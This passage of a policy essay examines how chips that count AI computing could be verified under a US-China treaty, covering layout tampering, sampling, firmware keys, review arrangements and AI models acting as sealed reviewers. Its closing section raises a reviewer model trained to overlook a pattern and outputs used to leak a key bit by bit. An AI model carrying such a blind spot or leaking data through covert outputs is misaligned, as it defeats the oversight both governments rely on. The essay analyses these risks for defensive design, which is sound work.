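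To see how much damage this could do, the researchers altered the layout of a small open-source processor called Ibex. Swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, gave every program the access reserved for the operating system. They changed only the design files and never manufactured the chip. An ordinary program would reveal the change as soon as it used a forbidden function, so a real attacker would want a hidden trigger, which takes more cells.

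The remedy is for the designer to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, so that no cell in the chip has a lookalike. For the 28-nanometre Ibex design, this added only 0.013% to the area and 0.022% to the power. States could require this of any verification chip, though it protects only against tampering after the design stage. A factory could also change the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering any shape, and detecting that requires more expensive imaging. The researchers expect lookalike cells to become more common in newer generations, but they tested nothing newer than 28 nanometres.

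### X-rays

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle reviewers could inspect every chip and leave it usable. *New X-ray world record*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, reports imaging part of a commercial processor in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres. But the sample was less than five thousandths of a millimetre wide and had been cut out of the chip. An earlier method from the same institute works on flat pieces without cutting out a tiny sample, and reached a resolution of about 19 nanometres on a chip made with a 16-nanometre process.

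Both methods used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, says such methods are too slow to inspect chips on a large scale. Laboratory machines that don't use a synchrotron produce much less sharp images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) cites resolutions of 100 to 150 nanometres for one type, which is far too coarse to tell a buffer from an inverter. That type also needs destructive preparation.

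X-rays are more useful for inspecting the package around the chip, where someone could hide an extra component. AI processors often share a package with stacks of memory. But fine wiring in a package is still hard to resolve, and large solder bumps distort the image, according to *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026). The paper proposes choosing dimensions and materials that make packages easier to inspect, which designers of verification chips could do from the start.

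### How many chips to destroy

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) points out that thorough inspection takes specialists, expensive equipment and a lot of time per device, so nobody can apply it to every chip. Reviewers therefore have to infer the state of a whole delivery from a sample.

Suppose someone has altered a fraction $f$ of the chips in a large delivery, and reviewers take apart $n$ chips chosen at random. Each chosen chip has a probability $1-f$ of being unaltered. The probability that all $n$ are unaltered is $(1-f)^n$, so the probability of catching at least one altered chip is

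$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

For 95% confidence, $(1-f)^n$ must be no more than 0.05, which gives $n \geq \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-f)$.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the delivery hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If a chip costs $30,000, a sample of 299 costs about $9 million and a sample of 2,995 about $90 million. The larger sample would be 3% of the price of a 100,000-chip delivery. Laboratory time may be the tighter limit. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, a single microscope would take more than six years to photograph one layer of a five-square-millimetre block on 299 chips.

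The formula assumes that the choice of chips to destroy is random. The supplier must hand over the whole batch before it learns that choice, and the remaining chips then go into use. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends it for destructive inspection of secure chips. Someone also has to make sure that nobody swaps the remaining chips later.

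The formula also assumes that reviewers always recognise an altered chip when they take it apart. If they recognise only half of them, 299 samples at $f = 1\%$ give 78% confidence instead of 95%, and they need 598 samples to get back to 95%. This assumes that they miss altered chips at random. If the altered cell looks identical to a genuine one, they will miss it every time, and destroying more chips will not help.

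A small number of altered chips is very hard to find. If ten chips in 100,000 are altered, a sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including one. Reviewers would have to destroy about 26,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding one, and 95,000 if only one chip were altered.

Sampling chips protects a verifier against large-scale cheating much better than it protects a prover against spying. A state that wants to train a forbidden model in secret needs many chips with disabled counters. If it alters 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 299 will probably expose it, and if it alters only ten, it gains almost no hidden computing power. But one altered chip in the right place might be enough to steal the prover's secrets.

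### Firmware, keys and updates

A chip can match its layout perfectly and still misbehave, because much of what it does depends on firmware, the built-in software that operates it. When the chip starts, it runs a short program, usually stored in it permanently at the factory, that checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. This process, called secure boot, is meant to ensure that the chip runs only approved software.

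The weak point is that firmware reports its own fingerprint, so a malicious startup program could report the fingerprint of the legitimate one, much as a rigged compiler can hide its own backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have to strip the memory that holds the startup program layer by layer and read the program directly. They also note that Apple could not use an update to fix a flaw that researchers found in its permanent startup program.

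The designer usually holds the private key that signs new firmware. A hostile designer could wait until the reviewers had finished and then sign an update that makes the counter ignore certain work, and every chip would accept it as genuine. To prevent this, the parties would have to cancel the designer's key, which such systems routinely allow, and agree on who may sign updates from then on, which may be harder.

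Each chip also needs its own private key to sign its reports. If someone at the factory kept a copy, they could forge the chip's reports on any computer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify key theft as the main security problem for chips that report their location, because a thief could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Destructively inspecting a sample of chips would not reveal the theft, since copying a key leaves no mark on the silicon. A chip could generate its key internally, but reviewers would then have to check the circuit that does so.

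To check firmware, the verifier also needs the fingerprint of the correct version, and cannot just rely on the designer's value. Baker and colleagues propose that both parties work it out together by simulating a correct startup in a protected environment that keeps the prover's code private. The correct firmware must then stay in place between inspections, and they suggest ways to monitor this, including a circuit that records any time the chip spends running other firmware, checks at random moments, and electricity meters that show whether the chip has been running continuously.

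### A vetted block that does nothing

Reviewing a small security block takes much less work than reviewing a whole processor, which is a strong argument for open-source blocks such as OpenTitan that many people have already examined. But Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy. A designer could include an exact copy of a vetted counter and connect it to only half of the chip's arithmetic units. Reviewers would find that the block matched the published design cell by cell, and it would correctly count everything that reached it, but it would miss the work done by the other half.

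To rule this out, reviewers have to trace every wire into and out of the block. They also have to show that the chip cannot do or report any work by a route that bypasses the block. This takes them back into parts of the chip they had hoped to skip. The upper layers have coarser wiring and are easier to photograph, so following the long connections there may take fairly little effort. But a bypass could also run through the crowded lower layers.

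Reviewing AI chips would be easier if they kept their security functions in one place. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, had no region devoted only to security. Nvidia's chips used a processor with duties beyond security, so reviewers would have to examine those duties too.

Some arms-control researchers avoid the problem by not using integrated circuits for the sensitive part. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a device for checking nuclear warheads whose signal passes through about 500 separate parts, each roughly a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray, bench-test or cut open any of them. A part could still have been tampered with, and the paper leaves open how inspectors would certify the parts or authenticate the rest of the equipment, such as the detector and its power supply. The approach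 works because the measurement is simple. A device that follows every operation of an AI processor could hardly be built from parts that large.

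## Whether controlled access suits AI verification chips

HCSEC helped one buyer check one supplier that wanted its business. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to convince two governments, each checking the other, and many of the chips would be in buildings that the suspected party controlled.

Suppose an American company designs a small security chip that counts an AI processor's operations, and data centres in the United States and China install it. China would worry that the chips in its own data centres could send out secrets or shut processors down on a signal from abroad, and that a hidden signal could pause the counters in American ones. The United States would worry less about the design, since one of its own companies made it, than about what Chinese engineers could do to the chips in their possession.

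Britain's task was simpler because Huawei's equipment was installed in Britain, where British engineers could examine any unit in service. To check the verification chips that count computing work in American data centres, Chinese reviewers would need samples from those centres, and the Americans would choose the samples unless the agreement let the reviewers choose.

A flaw in a verification chip would also be more useful to the reviewer who found it than a flaw in a Huawei router. GCHQ would have had to reach a router abroad to exploit its flaw, whereas a Chinese or American reviewer who discovered how to pause the chip's counter could use the trick on their own country's chips. Both sides would therefore have a motive to hide the flaws that matter most to the agreement.

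A chip designer would also have a different motive from Huawei, which tolerated HCSEC to protect its British sales. A company that opened its chip design to a rival state would mainly be helping two governments trust each other, so its own government would probably have to pay or compel it to do so.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In the summer of 2025 China publicly questioned whether the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia sold in China, had hidden functions, and there was no arrangement for checking. Washington had restricted sales of the chip to China in April, according to TRT World. CPO Magazine reported that the Trump administration granted a waiver in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

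Between those two decisions, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require chipmakers to include technology for tracking smuggled chips and would leave open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and provide relevant documents, Fortune (2025) reported. TRT World quotes the regulator's two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Neither ground concerned a particular circuit or piece of firmware in an H20.

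Nvidia's fullest answer was a public statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. The company denied that its chips contained any of the three. It said good product security came from "rigorous internal testing, independent validation" and compliance with global standards, but it did not name a validator or offer to show anyone a design. Much of the statement argued against the American proposals, which Nvidia compared to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in that chip.

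Chinese customers therefore had only Nvidia's own assurances about the H20. That August, the press reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip and that Nvidia had asked some suppliers to pause work on it. Neither the regulator nor Nvidia appears to have published the documents or a technical finding about the chip.

Nvidia also argued that a phone's "find my phone" function was no precedent for a kill switch, because it was optional software that the user controlled. Udinmwen reported that by December 2026 Nvidia was requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking tool. Nvidia made this demand openly and it concerned a software tool, so it does not make the 2025 denial false. But the tool was no longer optional for those operators, and a buyer who relied on the denial would have learned little about what Nvidia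 would later require.

A controlled-access review could have settled part of the dispute. Reviewers with the design files and firmware could have checked the version on sale for a tracking or shutdown function far more quickly than by photographing a large processor layer by layer. They could not have ruled out a later update required by American law, which seems to have been much of what worried the regulator.

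In the dispute, China objected to functions that could report a chip's location or switch it off, and some proposed verification chips would have those functions by design. Their designers could not deny that there was a kill switch, so they would have to show who could operate it and that the chip could transmit nothing beyond the agreed information.

### What researchers have proposed

Baker and colleagues propose keeping the verification hardware separate from the AI chip. Network taps would record data passing between machines, or sensors would measure such things as power use. To stop anyone from building spying functions into these devices, all parties would use one design, as simple as possible, that they had jointly examined and perhaps jointly developed. The prover would watch the devices being made, scan them, take a random sample apart and limit how much they could transmit. The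 verifier would rely on suppliers it trusted and on tamper-evident enclosures.

FlexHEG goes further by giving the added device control over the AI chip. The second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could encrypt its reports so that only the intended recipient could read them, and its firmware could enforce rules as well as record compliance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the parties could update the checks as technology and policy changed. This flexibility is useful, but after every update reviewers would have to establish again what the device does.

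Baker and colleagues also suggest that states might have some details of a verification system publicly vetted and keep others confidential, so that a cheat would have to worry about checks it did not know existed. Huawei kept its code secret from competitors, whereas a verifier would be keeping its methods secret from the party it was checking. A prover is unlikely to accept a device with secret functions next to its most valuable data. It might accept a device whose design was published if the only secrets were which records the verifier would examine and which tests it would run on them.

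Cankaya would give up on building chips that both rivals trust. In his system overview, he writes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for checking nuclear weapons, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He cites a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, show how two parties might manage without one. Their gateway sits where a data centre connects to the outside world, and it works like this:

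1. The gateway computes fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves, and sends the verifier only the fingerprints.
2. A glass splitter divides the light in the outgoing fibre, so the prover receives exactly what the verifier receives. The prover recomputes the fingerprints to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
3. The verifier later picks some fingerprints, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility, where the verifier's machines rerun the work.

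Each side still has to inspect the splitter, but it is two strands of glass fused together, which a person can examine with a microscope. The gateway's main limitation is that it would catch the results of forbidden work on their way out but would not directly stop the work. Guards would also have to make sure that no other wire or radio link left the building.

Controlled access can be useful whether the parties want one chip that everyone trusts or each side supplies its own processors. Reviewers have to understand the whole of a shared chip, but with separate processors they only have to check the simple parts in between, which requires much less disclosure.

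### How far along the hardware is

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, the work is still at the pilot stage, with projects such as Amodo's network taps.

A lack of money is one likely reason. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, enough for about 137 AI processors at $30,000 each, and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated forum post, reports that an early FlexHEG prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, but that the devices were not ready for use and no projects were active when it was written. IFP wants a publicly funded, open research programme to fill the gap.

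The gateway might be quicker. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. But a demonstration would only show that the gateway works when nobody is attacking it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilots, then attacks by world-class teams, then mass production. Some methods could require millions of devices, one for every AI chip.

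Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could already prevent violations in a known facility, because in the worst case someone can cut the power. They leave open whether monitoring from outside the chip would work for every type of chip. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require operators to switch off hardware when verification gives too little assurance, and inspectors to keep confirming that it is off.

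That rule would greatly strengthen a reviewer's position. Huawei could deliver equipment late year after year because the Oversight Board set no penalty for it, whereas a state that delayed a review under the draft treaty would risk having its processors sit idle.

### Three ways to organise the review

No government has set up a controlled-access review for an AI verification chip. HCSEC's rules and the researchers' proposals suggest three arrangements for reviewing one small security chip, and the table lists the terms each would need.

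| | A resident laboratory run by each side | A jointly staffed room | A third-party laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the sample chips | Each side, from the other's data centres as well as its own | Both sides, by a shared random draw | The laboratory, by a draw that both sides can check |
| Whose tools | Each side uses its own | Each side brings a set, which stays in the room | The laboratory uses its own, after both sides have examined them |
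| Who may publish | Each side publishes its own verdict | Both publish a joint verdict, and either may record an objection | The laboratory publishes its verdict and reasons, without design secrets |
| When someone finds a flaw | The side that found it has to choose to report it | Both sides see the finding together | The laboratory tells both sides at the same moment |
| When the design changes | Both laboratories repeat the review, and either can stall | The room reviews the change before anyone installs it | The laboratory reviews the change, if it still has funding and staff |

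The shared random draw prevents either side from steering the choice of chips on its own. Suppose there are 100,000 numbered chips. Each side secretly picks a number, attaches a long string of random characters and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. Neither side can now change its number, and the random characters keep the other side from guessing it. Both sides then reveal their numbers and random characters. If the American number is 61,204 and the Chinese number is 58,911, the total is 120,115, so they subtract 100,000 and take apart chip 20,115. The result is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random.

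Separate laboratories would be the most convincing to each government, because its own staff would report the findings, but they would also be the worst for secrecy. Huawei owned HCSEC and employed the reviewers. An American company would have no such control over a Chinese state laboratory that held its design files, much as camera makers have none over the Indian laboratories that hold their source code.

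Separate reviews would also make it easy to hide a flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has an independent 80% chance of finding an accidental way to pause the counter, and that neither would report it. There is a 64% chance that both find it, a 4% chance that neither does, and a 32% chance that only one side does and so has a secret way to cheat. If the two teams worked in one room and shared every result, there would be a 96% chance that both governments knew about the flaw. In practice the chance would be lower, because a reviewer could notice something, say nothing and investigate it at home.

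The room could use the layout that Baker and colleagues describe for a shared computer cluster. The verifier would supply and run the machines inside. The prover would control the space around them, block wires and radio signals, and check that nobody left with a storage device. Nuclear inspectors already work under comparable conditions, and representatives of the inspected state accompany them throughout.

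Controlled access is weakest at the joint verdict, which both sides must sign. HCSEC's Oversight Board worked by consensus and still published blunt reports, but GCHQ could settle disagreements. Neither the US nor China would give the other that power. Each side would need the right to publish a bare objection, without design details. Otherwise, either could suppress a bad result by refusing to sign.

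Baker and colleagues think that provers would be less afraid of theft or sabotage by a third party, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries for some of the work. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, call for neutral verification authorities and would concentrate the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

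A laboratory that is both neutral and skilled enough could be hard to find. Kaspersky said it had looked for an outside organisation to certify its code and found none, although it had reasons to give up easily. Inspecting chips is an even more specialised skill. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, helped run the best public test of matching silicon to layout, but the Chinese government may not regard a laboratory in a country allied with the United States as neutral.

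The best arrangement looks like a joint room for reviewing the design files, with each side opening sample chips in its own laboratory. The room would limit copying and make flaws harder to hide. Using home laboratories adds little risk of exposing the design, because a state that has the chips in its data centres can take them apart anyway. Staffing should be manageable, since about 40 people at HCSEC covered dozens of products and this review would cover one small chip. However, it would need more hardware specialists than HCSEC had.

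Both sides would have to agree in advance on what happens if reviewers find a serious flaw, because nobody can repair a circuit that is already in service. They might cancel the chips' keys and rely on inspectors instead, or switch the processors off. A government could then invent a flaw to shut down its rival's data centres. Using the same chip in both countries would discourage this, since the accuser's own processors would have to stop too, although the side with fewer of them would lose less.

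### Testing the arguments on Huawei and Kaspersky

The first argument for controlled access is that it protects designs. No leak of Huawei's code from Banbury is publicly known, but the reviewers there were Huawei's own employees. Echelon's review of ArcSight for the Russian state is closer to a review by a rival. HPE said that no code left its building, and critics objected that the reviewers could remember flaws. Controlled access would probably keep a chip's design fairly safe from a rival, but would do much less to protect knowledge of its flaws.

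A small security chip also contains few secrets. Its designers could use published blocks, and Baker and colleagues note that independent experts find open designs easier to attack in tests. One expert they interviewed knew of a hardware security laboratory that did 90% of its test attacks on open-source systems for this reason. The main secrets are in the AI processor the chip connects to and in the factory's cell libraries and production methods.

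Factories may refuse even supervised access to their production lines. CEZAMAT's *Limitations of auditability in production processes* asks who would let outsiders watch a production line full of trade secrets, and how those outsiders could know that the masks they were shown were the ones the factory used. Reviewers can partly answer the second question by comparing finished chips with the layout. The first question has no such answer, and Huawei's experience suggests that a supplier gives way only when refusing would do it serious harm.

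Controlled access can also begin while the parties are still arguing about publication, but useful results may take much longer. HCSEC opened in the year Britain and Huawei agreed on it, and Kaspersky's first centre opened about a year after the company announced it. But HCSEC waited 16 months to receive products' code together with the platform beneath it, and about seven years for complete code. It did not report its first match between source code and product until 2018. If a treaty needed a trusted chip within two years, a review that began with the treaty would probably finish too late. The parties would gain a lot by starting to review a candidate design now, before either has committed to using it.

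The long record of such reviews is also somewhat encouraging. HCSEC ran for more than a decade and survived American sanctions by moving to another company. But Britain and Huawei could always stop doing business with each other. Nobody has tried a permanent code laboratory where two rivals both depended on the result.

Critics can object that controlled access convinces only the people who are given it. Kaspersky's record strongly supports this objection, since 67 visits produced no published findings and had no visible effect on the American ban. The Oversight Board did better by publishing reports, but readers still had to trust the NCSC's account.

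The objection has less force in a treaty between two states, because both would have access. It is still serious for other countries, because the United States and China might both discover a flaw that lets either of them cheat and decide to tolerate it. In that case, other countries could not rely on the two powers' self-interest to make them watch each other closely.

The strongest objection is that cooperation can lapse, as it repeatedly did at HCSEC. Huawei missed deadlines and let the managing director's letter of authority expire, and a contractual matter limited what NCSC could choose to examine. US sanctions caused the worst interruption by cutting the laboratory off from equipment it was supposed to test. American export controls could do the same to a Chinese team reviewing an American chip, so an agreement would need to exempt the verification chips, their design files and the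 reviewers' tools. A later government could still withdraw the exemption.

Publication cannot lapse in this way, because nobody can take back a design that thousands of people have copied. It also lets countries that are not part of a controlled review examine the design. For a small security chip, it is therefore better to publish the design and firmware, as FlexHEG's designers recommend, and to use controlled access for what the owners will not publish. That would mainly be the connections to the AI processor, where reviewers could detect a decoy, and the factory files they need to compare a chip with its layout. If controlled access later broke down, the two sides would lose only part of their assurance.

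### AI systems as reviewers

Human reviewers remember the flaws they see, and searching them at the door can't prevent that. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do some of the reviewing, because an operator can wipe a machine's memory afterwards. Unlike fixed tests, agents can also follow up on what they find.

In a sealed review, the designer would load its files onto a computer with no outside connection, and the verifier would load an AI model. The model would analyse the design and produce a very short answer, and the two sides would then erase or destroy the computer's memory. A "pass" or "fail" is one bit. Naming one faulty block out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The designer could receive a full report and repair the fault, while the verifier learned only the verdict.

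However, a dishonest verifier could extract confidential data through many small outputs. It could instruct its model to answer "fail" whenever the first digit of a secret 128-bit key was 1, ask about the second digit in the next run, and have the whole key after 128 runs. The parties would have to limit the number of runs and agree on the questions in advance. Cankaya warns that a deliberate breakdown can also leak a bit, so the parties would need to limit faults too.

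The verifier would also take a risk, because its model would be in a rival's building. It could use a model that anyone can download, but this would probably be weaker than the best private ones.

The harder problem is trusting the model itself, since its makers could have trained it to overlook a certain pattern and the other side might never find out. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that an AI evaluator trusted by both sides would be very useful but would depend on favourable progress in AI. Each side could get around this by bringing its own model and requiring evidence for whatever the other side's model reports. If a model reports a flaw, it has to supply the exact input that pauses the counter, which both sides can try in a simulation. If it reports no flaw, it has to supply a proof.

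A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a small, simple program can check. The parties then need to trust the checker but not the model that wrote the proof. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that such proofs took a great deal of labour and were hard to apply to complex designs, though AI might reduce the work.

Baker and colleagues point to a software precedent, seL4, which appeared in 2009 and was the first general-purpose operating system fit for industrial use whose code had a formal proof of correctness. They add that secure operating systems have so far attracted little funding.

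Methods that work on software apply directly to firmware, which is software. Engineers have long used formal proofs on chip designs too. For the operation counter, let $c_t$ be the count at clock tick $t$ and $o_t$ the number of operations that the AI processor completes during that tick. The verifier wants a proof that, whatever other signals arrive,

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + o_t.$$

If the count starts at zero and updates correctly at every tick, it always equals the total. A secret pause signal would make the proof impossible, because for some input $c_{t+1} = c_t$ even though the processor was working. The proof covers every possible input, so nobody has to guess the signal.

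The prover wants a proof about secrecy. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are any two workloads with the same number of operations at every tick, the chip's output must be the same for both:

$$\text{out}(d_1) = \text{out}(d_2).$$

The output then cannot depend on the prover's model or data. "Output" has to include the timing of each message, or the chip could send secrets by slightly delaying some messages.

A proof covers only the property it states. A proof that the router's software can never crash with a memory error would not reveal the hidden second password, because that password causes no memory error. The counter raises a similar problem. A 64-bit counter returns to zero after $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, operations, which would take about five hours on a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the two sides agreed on a formula that allowed the counter to restart from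 zero, a valid proof would not rule out losing the count for most of a long training run.

Chip designers also have to fix a design's faults and prove it correct before the factory makes the chip, whereas programmers can do both after releasing a program. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites industry figures suggesting that ordinary checking may already take up 80% of design effort, and that the share of chips that work at the first attempt is at its lowest since 2004. The report adds that AI will increase the amount of checking by producing new designs faster.

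*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys research that applies language models to chip security and includes a case study on an AI accelerator. Proofs of both properties look like a reasonable goal for a small, published counter. A whole AI processor is far more complicated, and it would contain the connections through which work could bypass the counter. The proofs would also cover only the design code, not the later steps from netlist to layout to silicon, so the two governments would still have to take sample chips apart.
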